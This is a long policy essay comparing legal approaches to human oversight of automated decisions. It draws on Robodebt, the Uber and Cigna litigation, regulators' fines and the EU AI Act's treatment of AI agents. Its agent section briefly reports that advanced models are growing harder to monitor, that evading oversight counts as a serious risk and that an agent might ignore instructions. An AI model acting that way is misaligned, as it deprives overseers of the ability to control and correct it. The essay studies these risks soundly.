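The case for some kind of human check looks much stronger given what happened when the Australian government removed one. From 2015 to 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, the Department of Human Services looked for welfare overpayments by comparing the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Its software, which used no machine learning, divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as what the person had earned every fortnight.

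Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and lived on benefits for the other half. The tax record would show A$13,000. The software would average this to A$500 for every fortnight, including those with no work, and calculate a debt the person did not owe.

Before Robodebt, staff investigated such differences and could ask an employer for payslips. Under the scheme, the department instead wrote to the recipient and generally charged them the averaged debt if they could not explain the difference. Cases grew from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. In 2021 the Federal Court put the unlawful debts at at least A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people.

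The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that the law did not allow debts based on averaging income in this way. Among other things, the commission recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear route to review, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

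If a statute had required an official to check each debt against the person's actual fortnightly earnings, the department could not lawfully have run the scheme as it did. It would also have had little reason to try, because most of the expected savings came from not paying staff to do those checks. To go ahead, the government would have had to ask Parliament to repeal the duty and explain why.

Requiring only that an official approve each debt would have achieved far less, and approval would not have made the unlawful calculation lawful. Staff had sometimes used averaging before the scheme, and an official with thousands of letters to approve who saw only the averaged figure would have had little basis for refusing.

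A government that disregarded one law might not have obeyed another, either. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal cancelled some of the debts, but the department did not appeal against those rulings and continued the scheme for everyone else. Stopping it would have required someone with the authority to suspend the whole system on seeing the pattern, and enough independence from the department to use that authority.

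### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions that an overseer must meet to reduce risk effectively. The overseer must be able to change the outcome, know enough to see when and how to do so, be in control of their own attention and actions, and want to do the job properly. The table applies these conditions to the recruiter.

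| Condition | What the recruiter needs | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | A control that reverses a rejection before it goes out | A manager who routinely restores the tool's ranking |
| Understanding | The CV, the reasons for the score and the tool's known weaknesses | Too little time, or seeing the ranking before reading the CV |
| Self-control | Work that leaves them alert enough to notice an error | Exhaustion, or months of uneventful checking |
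| Fitting intentions | A wish to find people whom the tool wrongly rejected | A target for filling vacancies quickly |

The five abilities listed in Article 14(4) of the AI Act cover the first two conditions fairly well, but neither they nor the hiring company's duties under Article 26(2) deal with what the overseer wants. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an HR manager who has to prevent unfairness and also invite only the best candidates. These two duties conflict if the only way to correct an unfair shortlist is to invite people who look less suitable. A company could assign oversight to someone it doesn't judge by the speed or cost of hiring.

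Requiring overseers to explain their decisions may make them pay more attention, but it can also discourage them from overriding the system. If a company demands a report for every override and none for an approval, a recruiter has a reason to approve the system's recommendations. It would be better to ask for a short reason in both cases, or to examine a random sample of each.

An overseer who sees a low score first tends to notice whatever supports it, so Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers form their own view before seeing the system's output. They also recommend that overseers practise on the system's actual mistakes, which is more specific training than a general course on AI. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that the job should be stimulating and leave the overseer some autonomy. Reviewing rejections all day offers neither stimulation nor autonomy,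 so a company might rotate the work among recruiters.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties. The provider can design the screen and write the instructions, but the hiring company controls the recruiter's workload, training and working environment. They argue that Article 26 should also oblige the hiring company to make its overseers aware of the bias.

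Laux and Ruschemeier also warn against overcorrection. A vendor worried about Article 14 might design a tool that pushes recruiters to disagree with it, which would harm applicants whom the tool had ranked correctly. The correct ranking is also not always clear. In an example they take from earlier research, a vendor treats a selection rate for women below 80% of the men's rate as a sign of unfairness. If the company interviews three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, which should worry the recruiter. But interviewing one more woman would make the rates equal, and EU discrimination law does not rely on a fixed percentage. The recruiter needs guidance on when a pattern is serious enough to act on.

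In a separate article, *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Laux argued that institutions should not simply trust overseers, who may lack competence or have harmful incentives. At the hiring company, someone outside the recruitment team could periodically check the recruiters' approvals and overrides. Such checks would have been appropriate for the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, who used their discretion to favour applicants like themselves.

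### Blame without control

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of technology, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen to an overseer who lacks these conditions. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the person closest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, despite having little control over what happened, and this protects the system and the company behind it.

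In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car had been driving itself for nearly 20 minutes and alerted its operator only 0.2 seconds before the collision, too late for anyone to react. Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, but not Uber, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone, but they also criticised Uber for failing to guard against the complacency expected of someone who watches an uneventful road for hours.

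A recruiter could end up in a similar position. If the company gives them 36 seconds per file and the tool discriminates, the company can produce a record with the recruiter's name next to every rejection. South Korea's requirement to publish the overseer's name makes that person easy to find without giving them more control over the tool.

According to Sterz and colleagues, the recruiter would not be morally responsible. They hold that responsibility requires power over the outcome, enough knowledge, and self-control. These are also the first three of their conditions for effective oversight, so an overseer who lacks any of them can neither be effective nor be fairly blamed. A law that secures these conditions therefore helps the recruiter as well as the applicant.

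Overseers seem to notice when they lack control. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash. Their view is reasonable, but it may make them worse overseers, because people who think they can't affect the result have less reason to keep watching.

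### From presence to performance

Oversight has some purposes that error counts don't measure. *Better together* connects it with accountability, empathy and non-discrimination, and an applicant may want a human to answer for the decision. Goldenfein (2026), in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, adds human agency but finds that the benefits of all these purposes are hard to demonstrate. Either way, they offer little support for a rule that only requires a human to be present, because a recruiter who never opens the file shows the applicant no empathy and can't explain the rejection.

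A legislature guided by the evidence would require human oversight to meet a performance standard, which a vendor could test before selling a hiring tool. The vendor could plant known errors in a set of applications, have recruiters review them at a realistic pace, and count how many errors they corrected and how many correct rankings they made wrong. Testing the tool and the recruiters separately on the same applications would show whether the two together did better than either alone.

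The test would have to be fairly large. If recruiters caught 10 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly range from about 30% to 70%. If they caught 200 of 400, the range would narrow to about 45% to 55%. Few hiring companies could run a test that large, but a vendor with many customers could. Each company would still have to confirm that its own recruiters had as much time and authority as those in the test.

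Supporters of testing disagree about which legal text should require it. An article in The Parliament Magazine argued that the AI Act itself should require randomised trials for high-risk systems and keep a system off the market if people could not correct its biases. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards refer to the latest research, because the causes of automation bias differ between uses and are still poorly understood. A statute could require every vendor to test from the start without prescribing a method that later research might discredit. But someone would also have to decide how many errors an overseer may miss, and the right limit may differ between a hiring tool and a medical scanner. None of the experiments compares an oversight duty in a statute with the same duty in a regulation, so they don't show where a legislature should put it.

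## Which approach is easier to enforce?

A regulator that suspects the hiring company's oversight exists only on paper has to prove a breach of a particular provision, not just careless reviewing, before it can fine the company. The company holds most of the evidence the regulator needs. How hard the breach is to prove depends largely on the provision's wording.

### What the regulator has to prove

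The table assumes that each law allows fines and corrective orders. The "detailed duty" is the model clause that requires a trained person to have the information and authority to reverse any ranking before a rejection is sent.

| Text | Breach | Evidence | Likely defence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed duty in the statute | Nobody had the job, or the person lacked training, information or authority | Staff records, system permissions, interviews with recruiters | The recruiter could reverse any ranking but agreed with the tool | A fine, and an order to equip a reviewer and reopen rejections |
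| Named duty with delegated content | The company did not do what the regulations prescribe | The records that the regulations require | The company followed the regulations, or there were none to follow | A fine and an order to comply, once there are regulations |
| General risk-management duty | The company missed a risk or did not take reasonable measures against it | Risk assessments, error rates, expert evidence on normal practice | A bias test reduced the risk enough without a reviewer | A fine and an order to reduce the risk, perhaps without a reviewer |
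| Enabling clause without regulations | None | None | The company has no duty | None |

The detailed duty is easiest to enforce against a company that did nothing. If the regulator asks who could reverse the rankings and the company can't name anyone, the regulator has nearly proved its case. The duty is much harder to enforce against a company whose reviewer did the job badly, because the model clause specifies what the reviewer must have but barely covers what the reviewer must do.

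A named duty could be even easier to enforce if the regulations prescribe something the regulator can count. Under a general duty, the regulator has to show that the tool posed a risk and that a reasonable company would have done more about it. With only an enabling clause, the regulator would have to find a breach of some other law, such as the law against discrimination.

### One reviewer and 300 rejections

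In an example where all the figures are invented, a company's AI tool proposes 300 rejections a day, and one recruiter handles them all in 7.5 hours, or 90 seconds per file without a break. The recruiter overrides the tool in 0.5% of cases, which comes to 30 of the 6,000 files handled over 20 working days.

Very different ways of working could produce the same average. The recruiter might spend 90 seconds on every file, or ten seconds on each of 270 files and thirteen and a half minutes on each of the other 30. The second pattern could be a sensible way to concentrate on difficult cases, or it could mean that 270 applicants a day get no real review. The regulator would need the time spent on each file to detect the second pattern, and the files themselves to judge whether it was sensible.

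The override rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose all 30 overrides were right, and compare an accurate tool with an inaccurate one:

| | Accurate tool | Inaccurate tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections among the 6,000 proposed | 36 (0.6%) | 300 (5%) |
| Wrong rejections the recruiter reversed | 30 | 30 |
| Share of errors caught | 83% | 10% |
| Wrong rejections that went out | 6 | 270 |
| Errors to expect in a random sample of 400 confirmed rejections | 0.4 | 18 |

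The recruiter has the same override rate in both columns but is excellent in one and nearly useless in the other. The last row shows how a regulator could tell the two cases apart. Experienced recruiters who can't see the tool's ranking would re-examine 400 of the confirmed rejections. They would probably find no more than a couple of mistakes if the original recruiter is excellent, and around 18 if the recruiter is nearly useless. At ten minutes per file, the check would take one person about nine working days.

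Under the detailed duty, the 30 overrides help the company because they suggest the recruiter had the authority to reverse a ranking. The 90 seconds look bad, but the model clause doesn't mention time. It also doesn't require the company to support its overseer, as Article 26 of the EU's AI Act does.

How easily a regulator can enforce a named duty depends on the regulations. If they set a minimum of three minutes per file, a 7.5-hour day allows only 150 reviews, so the regulator can prove a breach from the daily total of 300 without arguing about the quality of the reviews. If they require only "appropriate" oversight, enforcement is hardly easier than it was before the minister wrote them.

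Of the four approaches, only the general duty would make the tool's accuracy directly affect the verdict. If a company sent out 270 wrong rejections in a month, that is strong evidence that its measures were inadequate. A company that sent out six has probably done enough, even if it spent only 90 seconds on each file. But the regulator must first take the sample, then defend its judgement of who deserved an interview. Under the enabling clause, neither the 90-second reviews nor the 270 wrong rejections would prove a breach.

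### What courts have made of token reviewers

The most useful court decision so far concerns Uber, which closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. Four drivers argued that these were solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, and Uber replied that its risk team had made the final decision. An Amsterdam court accepted Uber's account in 2021 because the drivers hadn't contested it, and Dutch civil courts treat uncontested statements as proved (EU Law Analysis, 2021).

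The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed most of that result in April 2023. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber described a final review by two members of the risk team, under protocols that required them to analyse facts beyond the software's signal. But Uber did not explain how the reviewers had influenced the decisions on three of the drivers, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted those drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases the team had decided after talking to the driver. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". The other driver lost because Uber had held an interview with that driver before closing the account, which made real human involvement plausible.

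Both courts applied the same law and heard the same basic explanation from Uber, but the second court required Uber to back it up and didn't accept a written protocol as enough. For the hiring company, this suggests that a policy telling recruiters to read every CV would count for little without some evidence that they did.

The drivers won, but they did not get their explanations quickly because Uber failed to comply with the order to explain its decisions. In October 2023, a court imposed €584,000 in penalty payments, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* by ADCU, the drivers' union that helped bring the case.

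Patients sued Cigna, an American health insurer, alleging that its doctors had used an algorithm called PxDx to refuse more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, quote a former company doctor describing the reviews: "We literally click and submit". A recruiter could read a short CV in 90 seconds, but nobody can open and read a patient's file in 1.2, so the average alone, if accurate, would be strong evidence that the doctors weren't reading the files. Cigna has called the reporting "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

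The judge has not ruled on whether the allegations are true, but in March 2025 he let part of the case continue. The insurance plans provided that a "medical director" would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had discretion to use an algorithm for this, but the judge disagreed because of that wording, according to Mondaq's *Federal court refuses to dismiss challenge*. The text was a contract, not a statute, but the ruling is decent evidence for naming a person in the text of a law. If the plans had promised only "reasonable claims procedures", Cigna could have argued that the algorithm qualified.

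The same ruling shows how little an outsider can prove. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed the algorithm claims of three of the six patients. A Cigna medical officer had stated that the company sent a separate letter for every PxDx refusal, and that these three had no such letter on file. The patients believed that Cigna often hid its use of the algorithm, but they had no evidence. A rejected job applicant would have the same difficulty proving that a tool was involved, let alone that the recruiter barely reviewed the decision.

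Proof is also slow and expensive. The patients sued in July 2023. By August 2026, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the parties proposed that written arguments on whether the case could become a class action run until March 2027. A regulator with the power to inspect the company's system and re-examine 400 files could learn more in two weeks.

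### The breach that regulators choose

German data protection authorities have preferred to fine companies for failing to explain automated decisions, which is easier to prove than poor human review. In September 2025 Hamburg's commissioner announced a fine of €492,000 against a financial company whose algorithm had refused credit cards to people with good credit, with no human involved. The fine was for failing to explain the refusals, although Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000 Fine* (2025) presents the case as a warning about automated decisions. Customers who asked for reasons received boilerplate, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. Berlin's commissioner fined a bank €300,000 for a similar failure to explain an automated refusal, as IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank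 over automated decision-making* reports.

The regulator can prove such a breach with little more than the customer's question and the company's answer. This is a reason to pair any duty of oversight with duties that have visible results, such as giving a written reason for each rejection. But a regulator short of staff may then keep fining companies for bad letters and never check who reads the CVs.

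Austria's regulator has accepted a simple workload calculation, though in a company's favour. An energy supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft, argued that it needed automated credit checks because it received 6,000 to 10,000 applications a month. PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* reports that manual checks, at 30 minutes each, would have taken about 18 full-time employees. That is the staff needed for 6,000 applications if each employee works roughly 167 hours a month. By the same calculation, the recruiter's 300 files would need 20 people. A company that had used such an estimate to justify full automation would later struggle to explain why 90 seconds was enough.

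### Records that can show oversight

Ordinary logs may not be enough to settle such disputes, though requiring companies to keep them is the obvious way to prepare. Suppose the entry for an applicant shows that the recruiter clicked "confirm" at 10:04. Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that such a record can't establish whether a person was able to intervene. That depends on whether they had authority at the moment of the decision and enough time to act, and the log records neither.

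The hiring company's log would therefore also have to show that the recruiter's account could reverse the ranking without a manager's approval, and how long the rejection letter waited before it went out. Recording which documents the recruiter opened would help. Janssen predicts that adding more entries without this information will help less and less. He has designed an experiment with expert panels to test this, but the report contains no results.

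Better records don't guarantee better oversight. Someone can falsify a log, and a recruiter with full authority and a whole day to act may still click without thinking. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* similarly argues that a regulator can't directly observe the ability to override that Article 14 requires, and that the visible procedures, such as appointing and training someone, are "a poor proxy" for it.

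The law can also help by setting who bears the burden of proof when records are missing. A company that must prove its reviewer could intervene has a reason to keep the right records, but if the regulator must prove the reviewer could not, the company may be better off keeping few. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive was meant to make proof easier for private claimants, but the Commission withdrew it in February 2025. The revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, includes duties to disclose evidence and some presumptions in the claimant's favour. However, it mainly covers injury and property damage, so it is unlikely to help someone who only lost a chance at a job.

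### The price of precision

Someone has to pay for working out what "effective oversight" means, either before companies act or afterwards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyses this choice. In Kaplow's terms, lawmakers decide in advance what a rule requires, such as a minimum of three minutes per file. A court or regulator decides what a standard, such as "effective oversight", requires when applying it to something a company has already done. Rules usually cost more to create, but standards usually cost more to use because every company has to pay for advice on what they mean and every court has to work it out again.

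Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a precise rule on reviewing job applications costs 2 million to research, consult on and write, and saves each deployer 5,000 in legal advice. The rule would break even at 400 deployers. With 1,000 deployers, the net saving would be 3 million, while with 100 there would be a net loss of 1.5 million. If the rule also saved the regulator 25,000 on each of 20 investigations, it would break even at 300 deployers.

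Many companies hire people in much the same way, so a precise rule is probably worth writing for them. One is probably not worth writing for a dam-control system with five operators, since each could discuss its arrangements with the regulator. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply with the law if they can find out cheaply what it requires. A recruitment manager, for example, can follow a three-minute minimum without consulting a lawyer.

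Precise rules also fit some cases badly. A three-minute minimum would waste time on an applicant for a driving job who has no licence, and it would be far too short for a scientist with a twenty-page CV. More detailed rules could separate these cases, but they would take more work to write and follow.

None of this determines whether the legislature or a ministry should write the rule. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates how precise a law is from when its details are fixed, and who fixes them is a further choice. The texts already in use include all four combinations:

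| | Precise | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| Written by legislators | Colorado's description of a reviewer | "Effectively" in Article 14 of the AI Act |
| Written by officials | California's three conditions for human involvement | The US memorandum's call for oversight that suits the use |

For the hiring company, a three-minute minimum in a regulation is as clear as one in a statute, provided the regulation exists when the recruiter opens the file. If 1,000 deployers have already paid for advice on a vague duty by the time it arrives, they have spent 5 million that an earlier rule would have saved. A regulation also gives the company an extra defence, that the minister exceeded the powers in the statute. So the argument that precise law is easier to enforce supports detailed regulations about as well as detailed statutes, but it doesn't support an unused power to make regulations.

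### Adding a person to escape the law

Some laws apply only when no person takes a real part in the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR works this way, as do South Korea's duties for hiring tools, on the ministry's reading. A company can try to avoid such laws cheaply by adding a person who does very little. If a recruiter costs €30 an hour, reviewing 300 files costs €25 at ten seconds each, €225 at ninety seconds each, and €1,500 at ten minutes each.

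People may not get an explanation of a decision that goes against them if a human was involved in making it. In the Uber litigation, the Court of Appeal limited the GDPR's right to information about a decision's logic to solely automated decisions. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the rulings, Metikoš (2023) objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person formally decides. Metikoš prefers the position of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for this information although the decision was not fully automated. The abandoned AI Liability Directive had a similar gap. Wilson and colleagues note that it left out systems in which a human played a role, which rewarded companies for claiming to have a "human in the loop" without giving specifics.

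A law can test whether the person overseeing the system has real authority, as California's regulations and the European guidelines on Article 22 do. The regulator can collect the evidence fairly easily by looking at job descriptions and system permissions and asking recruiters whether they have ever overruled the tool. This test can identify people who need a manager's signature to overrule it. It is less likely to identify people who have the authority but don't use it, unless the law also requires a review of each decision, as California's regulations do, and the company has records of those reviews.

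An audit of outcomes, like the sample of 400 files, can catch that person. It is harder to fake, but it happens after applicants have lost their chance, and experienced recruiters may disagree about who should have had an interview. It also needs many decisions. A company that rejects 60 people a year would wrongly reject about three at an error rate of 5%, and usually one or none at 1%. A regulator could easily mistake one error rate for the other.

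A legislature can also remove the incentive to add a nominal reviewer by applying the law whether or not a person makes the final decision. The AI Act largely does this when it classifies hiring tools, as does Colorado's test of whether the tool "materially influenced" the rejection. The drawback is that companies with conscientious recruiters also have to comply, but they should find it easiest to show that they do. It seems best to define the law's scope this way and use tests of authority and outcomes to judge whether a company has met its duty.

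A company is easier to pursue if it has no human reviewers. In a Dutch collective claim described in de Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation alleges that Uber sets drivers' pay and assigns rides without human intervention. If the foundation can prove this, the court won't have to assess how carefully anyone reviewed the decisions, though Uber may have other defences.

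### Is a vague oversight duty any better than a general one?

A sceptic could argue that "shall ensure human oversight" is no easier to enforce than "shall take reasonable measures". This is mostly true for the recruiter with 90 seconds per file, because under either text the regulator would end up arguing about whether the company had done enough, using the same logs and experts.

The explicit duty still helps in two ways. If nobody was overseeing the tool, the regulator has to prove only that fact. The company also can't substitute a bias test for a person, which matters because passing the test wouldn't help an applicant whose foreign degree the tool had misread. These advantages are limited, and a legislature that wants more from an explicit duty has to specify what it requires.

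A general duty may also require human oversight without mentioning it. If the vendor's instructions recommend that someone check each rejection, and most similar employers do so, a company that skips the check will have trouble arguing that its measures are reasonable. After a few successful cases, everyone might treat the general duty as if it included oversight. But someone has to bring those cases, and until then each company can claim that its situation is different. Official guidance could establish sooner that the duty includes oversight.

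The general duty also covers a failure that the detailed one misses. The company with the inaccurate tool could give its recruiter training, information and full authority, satisfy the model clause and still send out 270 wrong rejections a month. If the law included both duties, a regulator could enforce the detailed one against companies with no real overseer and the general one against companies whose overseer isn't catching the errors.

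### The risk of box-ticking

Precise duties can encourage companies to do only what the regulator counts. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into checks that an assessor can carry out. These checks are either controls, which look at procedures and safeguards, or tests, which measure how a system behaves. The paper lists seven checks for human oversight, including whether an operator can take over the system and whether there are tamper-evident logs. All seven are controls, while five of the seven checks for technical robustness are tests.

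Under that list, an assessor could approve the hiring company's arrangements without finding out whether its recruiter had ever caught a mistake. Three of the seven checks concern users' consent and preferences, which are of little use to an applicant who never uses the tool. The list is one research team's proposal, and they don't present it as complete, but it shows how easily a duty to oversee effectively can turn into a documentation requirement.

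Vague duties don't avoid this problem, since a company that is unsure what the law requires also tends to collect documents. Uber, for example, had protocols even though the GDPR never mentions them. A law protects people better if at least one requirement depends on results. A recruiter can satisfy a three-minute minimum by leaving each file open while answering email, but if the tool is inaccurate, checking a sample of 400 rejections will expose that recruiter. If the check finds few wrongful rejections, the regulator may never learn that the recruiter skipped the reviews, but few applicants will have been harmed.

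## Which approach adapts better as AI changes?

Governments that put off deciding on human oversight often argue that AI changes too quickly for a statute to keep up. For example, a rule that gives recruiters at least three minutes per file is easy to enforce, but it would make little sense if software handled whole job applications and recruiters stopped opening files.

### When is it worth waiting?

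The argument for waiting is that lawmakers who write early know little about which kinds of oversight work, and that statutes are slow to change. If both claims are right, a detailed statute could keep a bad practice in force for years, while a legislature that waited could learn from research and from companies' experience. The drawback of waiting is the harm that AI systems do before rules are in place.

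Suppose the right oversight rule would prevent 1,000 wrongful rejections a year and a wrong one would prevent none. A legislature that acts now has a 60% chance of picking the right rule, and one that waits two years has a 90% chance. The table shows how many wrongful rejections each choice would prevent on average over ten years. These made-up figures leave out what companies would spend to comply with a wrong rule, which would favour waiting.

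| | Nobody corrects a wrong rule | The legislature corrects a wrong rule after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Write the rule now | 6,000 | 8,400 |
| Wait two years, with a rule certain to follow | 7,200 | 7,600 |
| Wait two years, with a one-in-four chance that no rule follows | 5,400 | 5,700 |

With these numbers, waiting is better only if nobody would correct a wrong rule and a later rule is certain to come, and neither is safe to assume. The EU amended its AI Act in about eight months, and Vietnam replaced AI provisions that had been in force for only two months, so legislatures can evidently move quickly. However, the EU mainly postponed duties, which is easier than fixing a faulty one.

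Later regulation requires someone with the legal power to make the rule, a deadline for using that power, and a political reason to act. Ontario's cabinet has the power under the province's 2024 Act. Hicks Morley's *Human Resources Legislative Update* (2026) reports that the province filed two regulations under the Act in March 2026, sixteen months after it became law, and that neither dealt with AI. The cabinet can therefore make regulations when it wants to, but nothing in the Act gives it a reason to make one on AI.

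Lawmakers also learn nothing by waiting unless someone collects evidence in the meantime. In an entry on the Act that an OECD analyst added to the OECD's policy database in September 2026, the measures of progress are the passing of the law, consultations and the development of regulations. The cabinet could not learn from these whether a school board's staff catch an AI system's mistakes.

### From screening tool to agent

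AI agents are a good test of the argument because they spread only after the EU had settled the text of Article 14. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, with little or no human approval along the way. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) describe a recruitment agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates, questions them by chat, books interviews and drafts rejection emails.

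The AI Act covers this agent even though it never mentions agents. According to Nannini and colleagues, legislators defined an AI system by what it does so they would not have to update the definition whenever the technology changed. The agent is high-risk because it is for recruitment, so Article 14 will apply to it without amendment.

It is less clear that anyone can comply. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that three of the abilities Article 14 requires are hard to provide for agents:

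- **Monitoring.** An agent can act faster than a person can follow, and it may pass work to other agents.
- **Interpreting.** People have a limited understanding of how agents reach their decisions, and the vendor may not get enough information from the company that made the underlying model.
- **Stopping.** An automatic shutdown needs someone to specify in advance what should trigger it, which is difficult for an agent that meets new situations. Undoing the agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to. The hiring company can restore a ranking, but it can't unsend a rejection.

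Some of an agent's failures also become visible only over time. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop for a month. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked, and the shop lost money. Someone approving each sale might have seen nothing alarming. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a recruitment agent could still disadvantage a group of applicants through many small choices that each look reasonable.

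*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute on 2 December 2026, finds that the most advanced AI models are becoming harder to oversee because several properties that help monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. One common monitoring method is to read the text in which a model works through a problem. A statute that had prescribed this method when it looked reliable would now need amending, which supports the case against putting such detail in law early.

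However, later documents from officials and experts have not dealt with agents much better. Nannini and colleagues found that by early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, and that the Commission's help desk described its thinking on them as "only preliminary". They also cite a report in which The Future Society, a non-profit, expected the European technical standards to fall short on agents.

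Even a flexible document covers a new technology only if someone writes that part. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models came out in July 2025, when companies were already selling agents. It lists the ability to evade human oversight as a source of serious risk, but *Regulating AI Agents* finds little in it about how to control an agent, such as procedures for supervision or an emergency stop.

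### Setting limits before the agent starts

If nobody can approve every step an AI agent takes, people can decide beforehand what it may do. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose a three-phase cycle in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. The person responsible first writes down the agent's rules, constraints and values, and the conditions under which it must hand a case to a human. The agent then works within those limits. Afterwards the person checks what it did and why, and revises the limits for the next round.

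The hiring company might let its agent read CVs, check qualifications and book interviews on its own, but require a recruiter to approve every rejection. It might also tell the agent to stop and ask when unsure how to value a foreign degree. Suppose the agent takes 12 actions for each of 400 applicants. A recruiter who spent 20 seconds approving each action would need almost 27 hours for all 4,800. If only the 360 rejections need approval, the recruiter can spend three minutes on each and finish in 18 hours.

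It isn't always obvious which steps are risky, though. The agent might ask some applicants to explain a gap in their CV and not ask others. The applicants it questioned would then have fuller files, and a recruiter reviewing the rejections might reasonably conclude that they were stronger. Approving rejections would not reveal the unequal questioning. Someone would have to compare the agent's behaviour across many applicants, which is why the third phase matters as much as the first.

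Nannini and colleagues recommend restricting an agent's access to other systems through controls outside the model. For example, the company could set its email system to require a recruiter's code before sending a rejection. The limit would then hold even if the agent ignored an instruction not to send rejections.

Baum and colleagues argue that their approach is compatible with Article 14. Records that people can check against the limits would help an overseer understand and monitor the agent. Limits written as reasons, such as "protect applicants with career breaks from unfair treatment", would help the overseer interpret the agent's choices. The handover conditions and the ability to change the limits would let the overseer override or stop the agent.

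*Regulating AI Agents* is much more sceptical, because it reads the article as assuming that an overseer can understand the agent's behaviour in real time. The text partly supports that reading, since it requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Limits set beforehand would probably not be enough by themselves, and Baum and colleagues treat them as a complement to live intervention.

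The two papers also identify different weaknesses in how the Act divides duties between vendors and hiring companies. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that a vendor must specify oversight measures, but that the hiring company's duty to follow instructions may not clearly oblige it to set up complex ones. Baum and colleagues think Article 26 could require the hiring company to write the limits, but that doing so might count as a substantial modification, which would make the company a provider with all of a vendor's duties. A cautious company might therefore keep the vendor's default limits even if they suited its vacancies badly. Guidance could settle this question quickly.

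Written limits can also become another form of box-ticking if a company keeps a list of constraints and a schedule of inspections but never changes anything as a result. Baum and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They also concede that today's agents do not appear to meet their conditions, and conclude that companies should hold back high-risk agents until they do. Nannini and colleagues similarly say that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the AI Act.

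### Results or methods?

A legislature might have written either of two clauses for the original screening tool. The first requires a recruiter to approve each of the system's actions. The second requires the company to ensure that a competent person can find and correct a wrongful rejection before it does lasting harm. Both work for a tool that only ranks. Once the company switches to an agent, the first clause requires 4,800 approvals, and the recruiter will either spend most of a week on them or click without looking. The second clause still makes sense, and the company can change how it complies.

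So a duty to achieve a result adapts to new technology better than a prescribed method does, though it costs more to enforce, as vague duties generally do. *Regulating AI Agents* describes a similar trade-off in the EU's flexible standards and code, which may adapt well but lead companies to interpret them differently. Vagueness is less of a problem if the regulator can measure the result. For example, experienced recruiters could re-examine a random sample of 400 rejections in the same way whether a ranking tool or an agent had produced them.

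Article 14 falls between the two clauses. It requires effective oversight, which is a result, but also lists abilities that suggest a method. Even that list is somewhat flexible, since it allows "a similar procedure" in place of a stop button.

A duty to achieve a result also works as a ban if no available method can achieve it, which legislators may not intend. Under a strict reading of Article 14, a company could not use an agent for hiring if nobody could oversee it, however cheap or accurate it was. That may well be the right outcome for decisions about people's livelihoods, but vendors and employers would press for an exemption. Ministers who wrote the duty in regulations could relax it themselves, while changing a statutory duty would require open debate.

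### How long the rules have taken

The next table shows how long applicants have waited, or will wait, between the passing of a law and the day its provisions on human oversight first bind anyone. Waits are rounded to the nearest month, with 5 December 2026 as the present date.

| Law | Enacted | Oversight content binding | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, recruitment and other listed uses | 13 June 2024 | 2 December 2027 | 42 |
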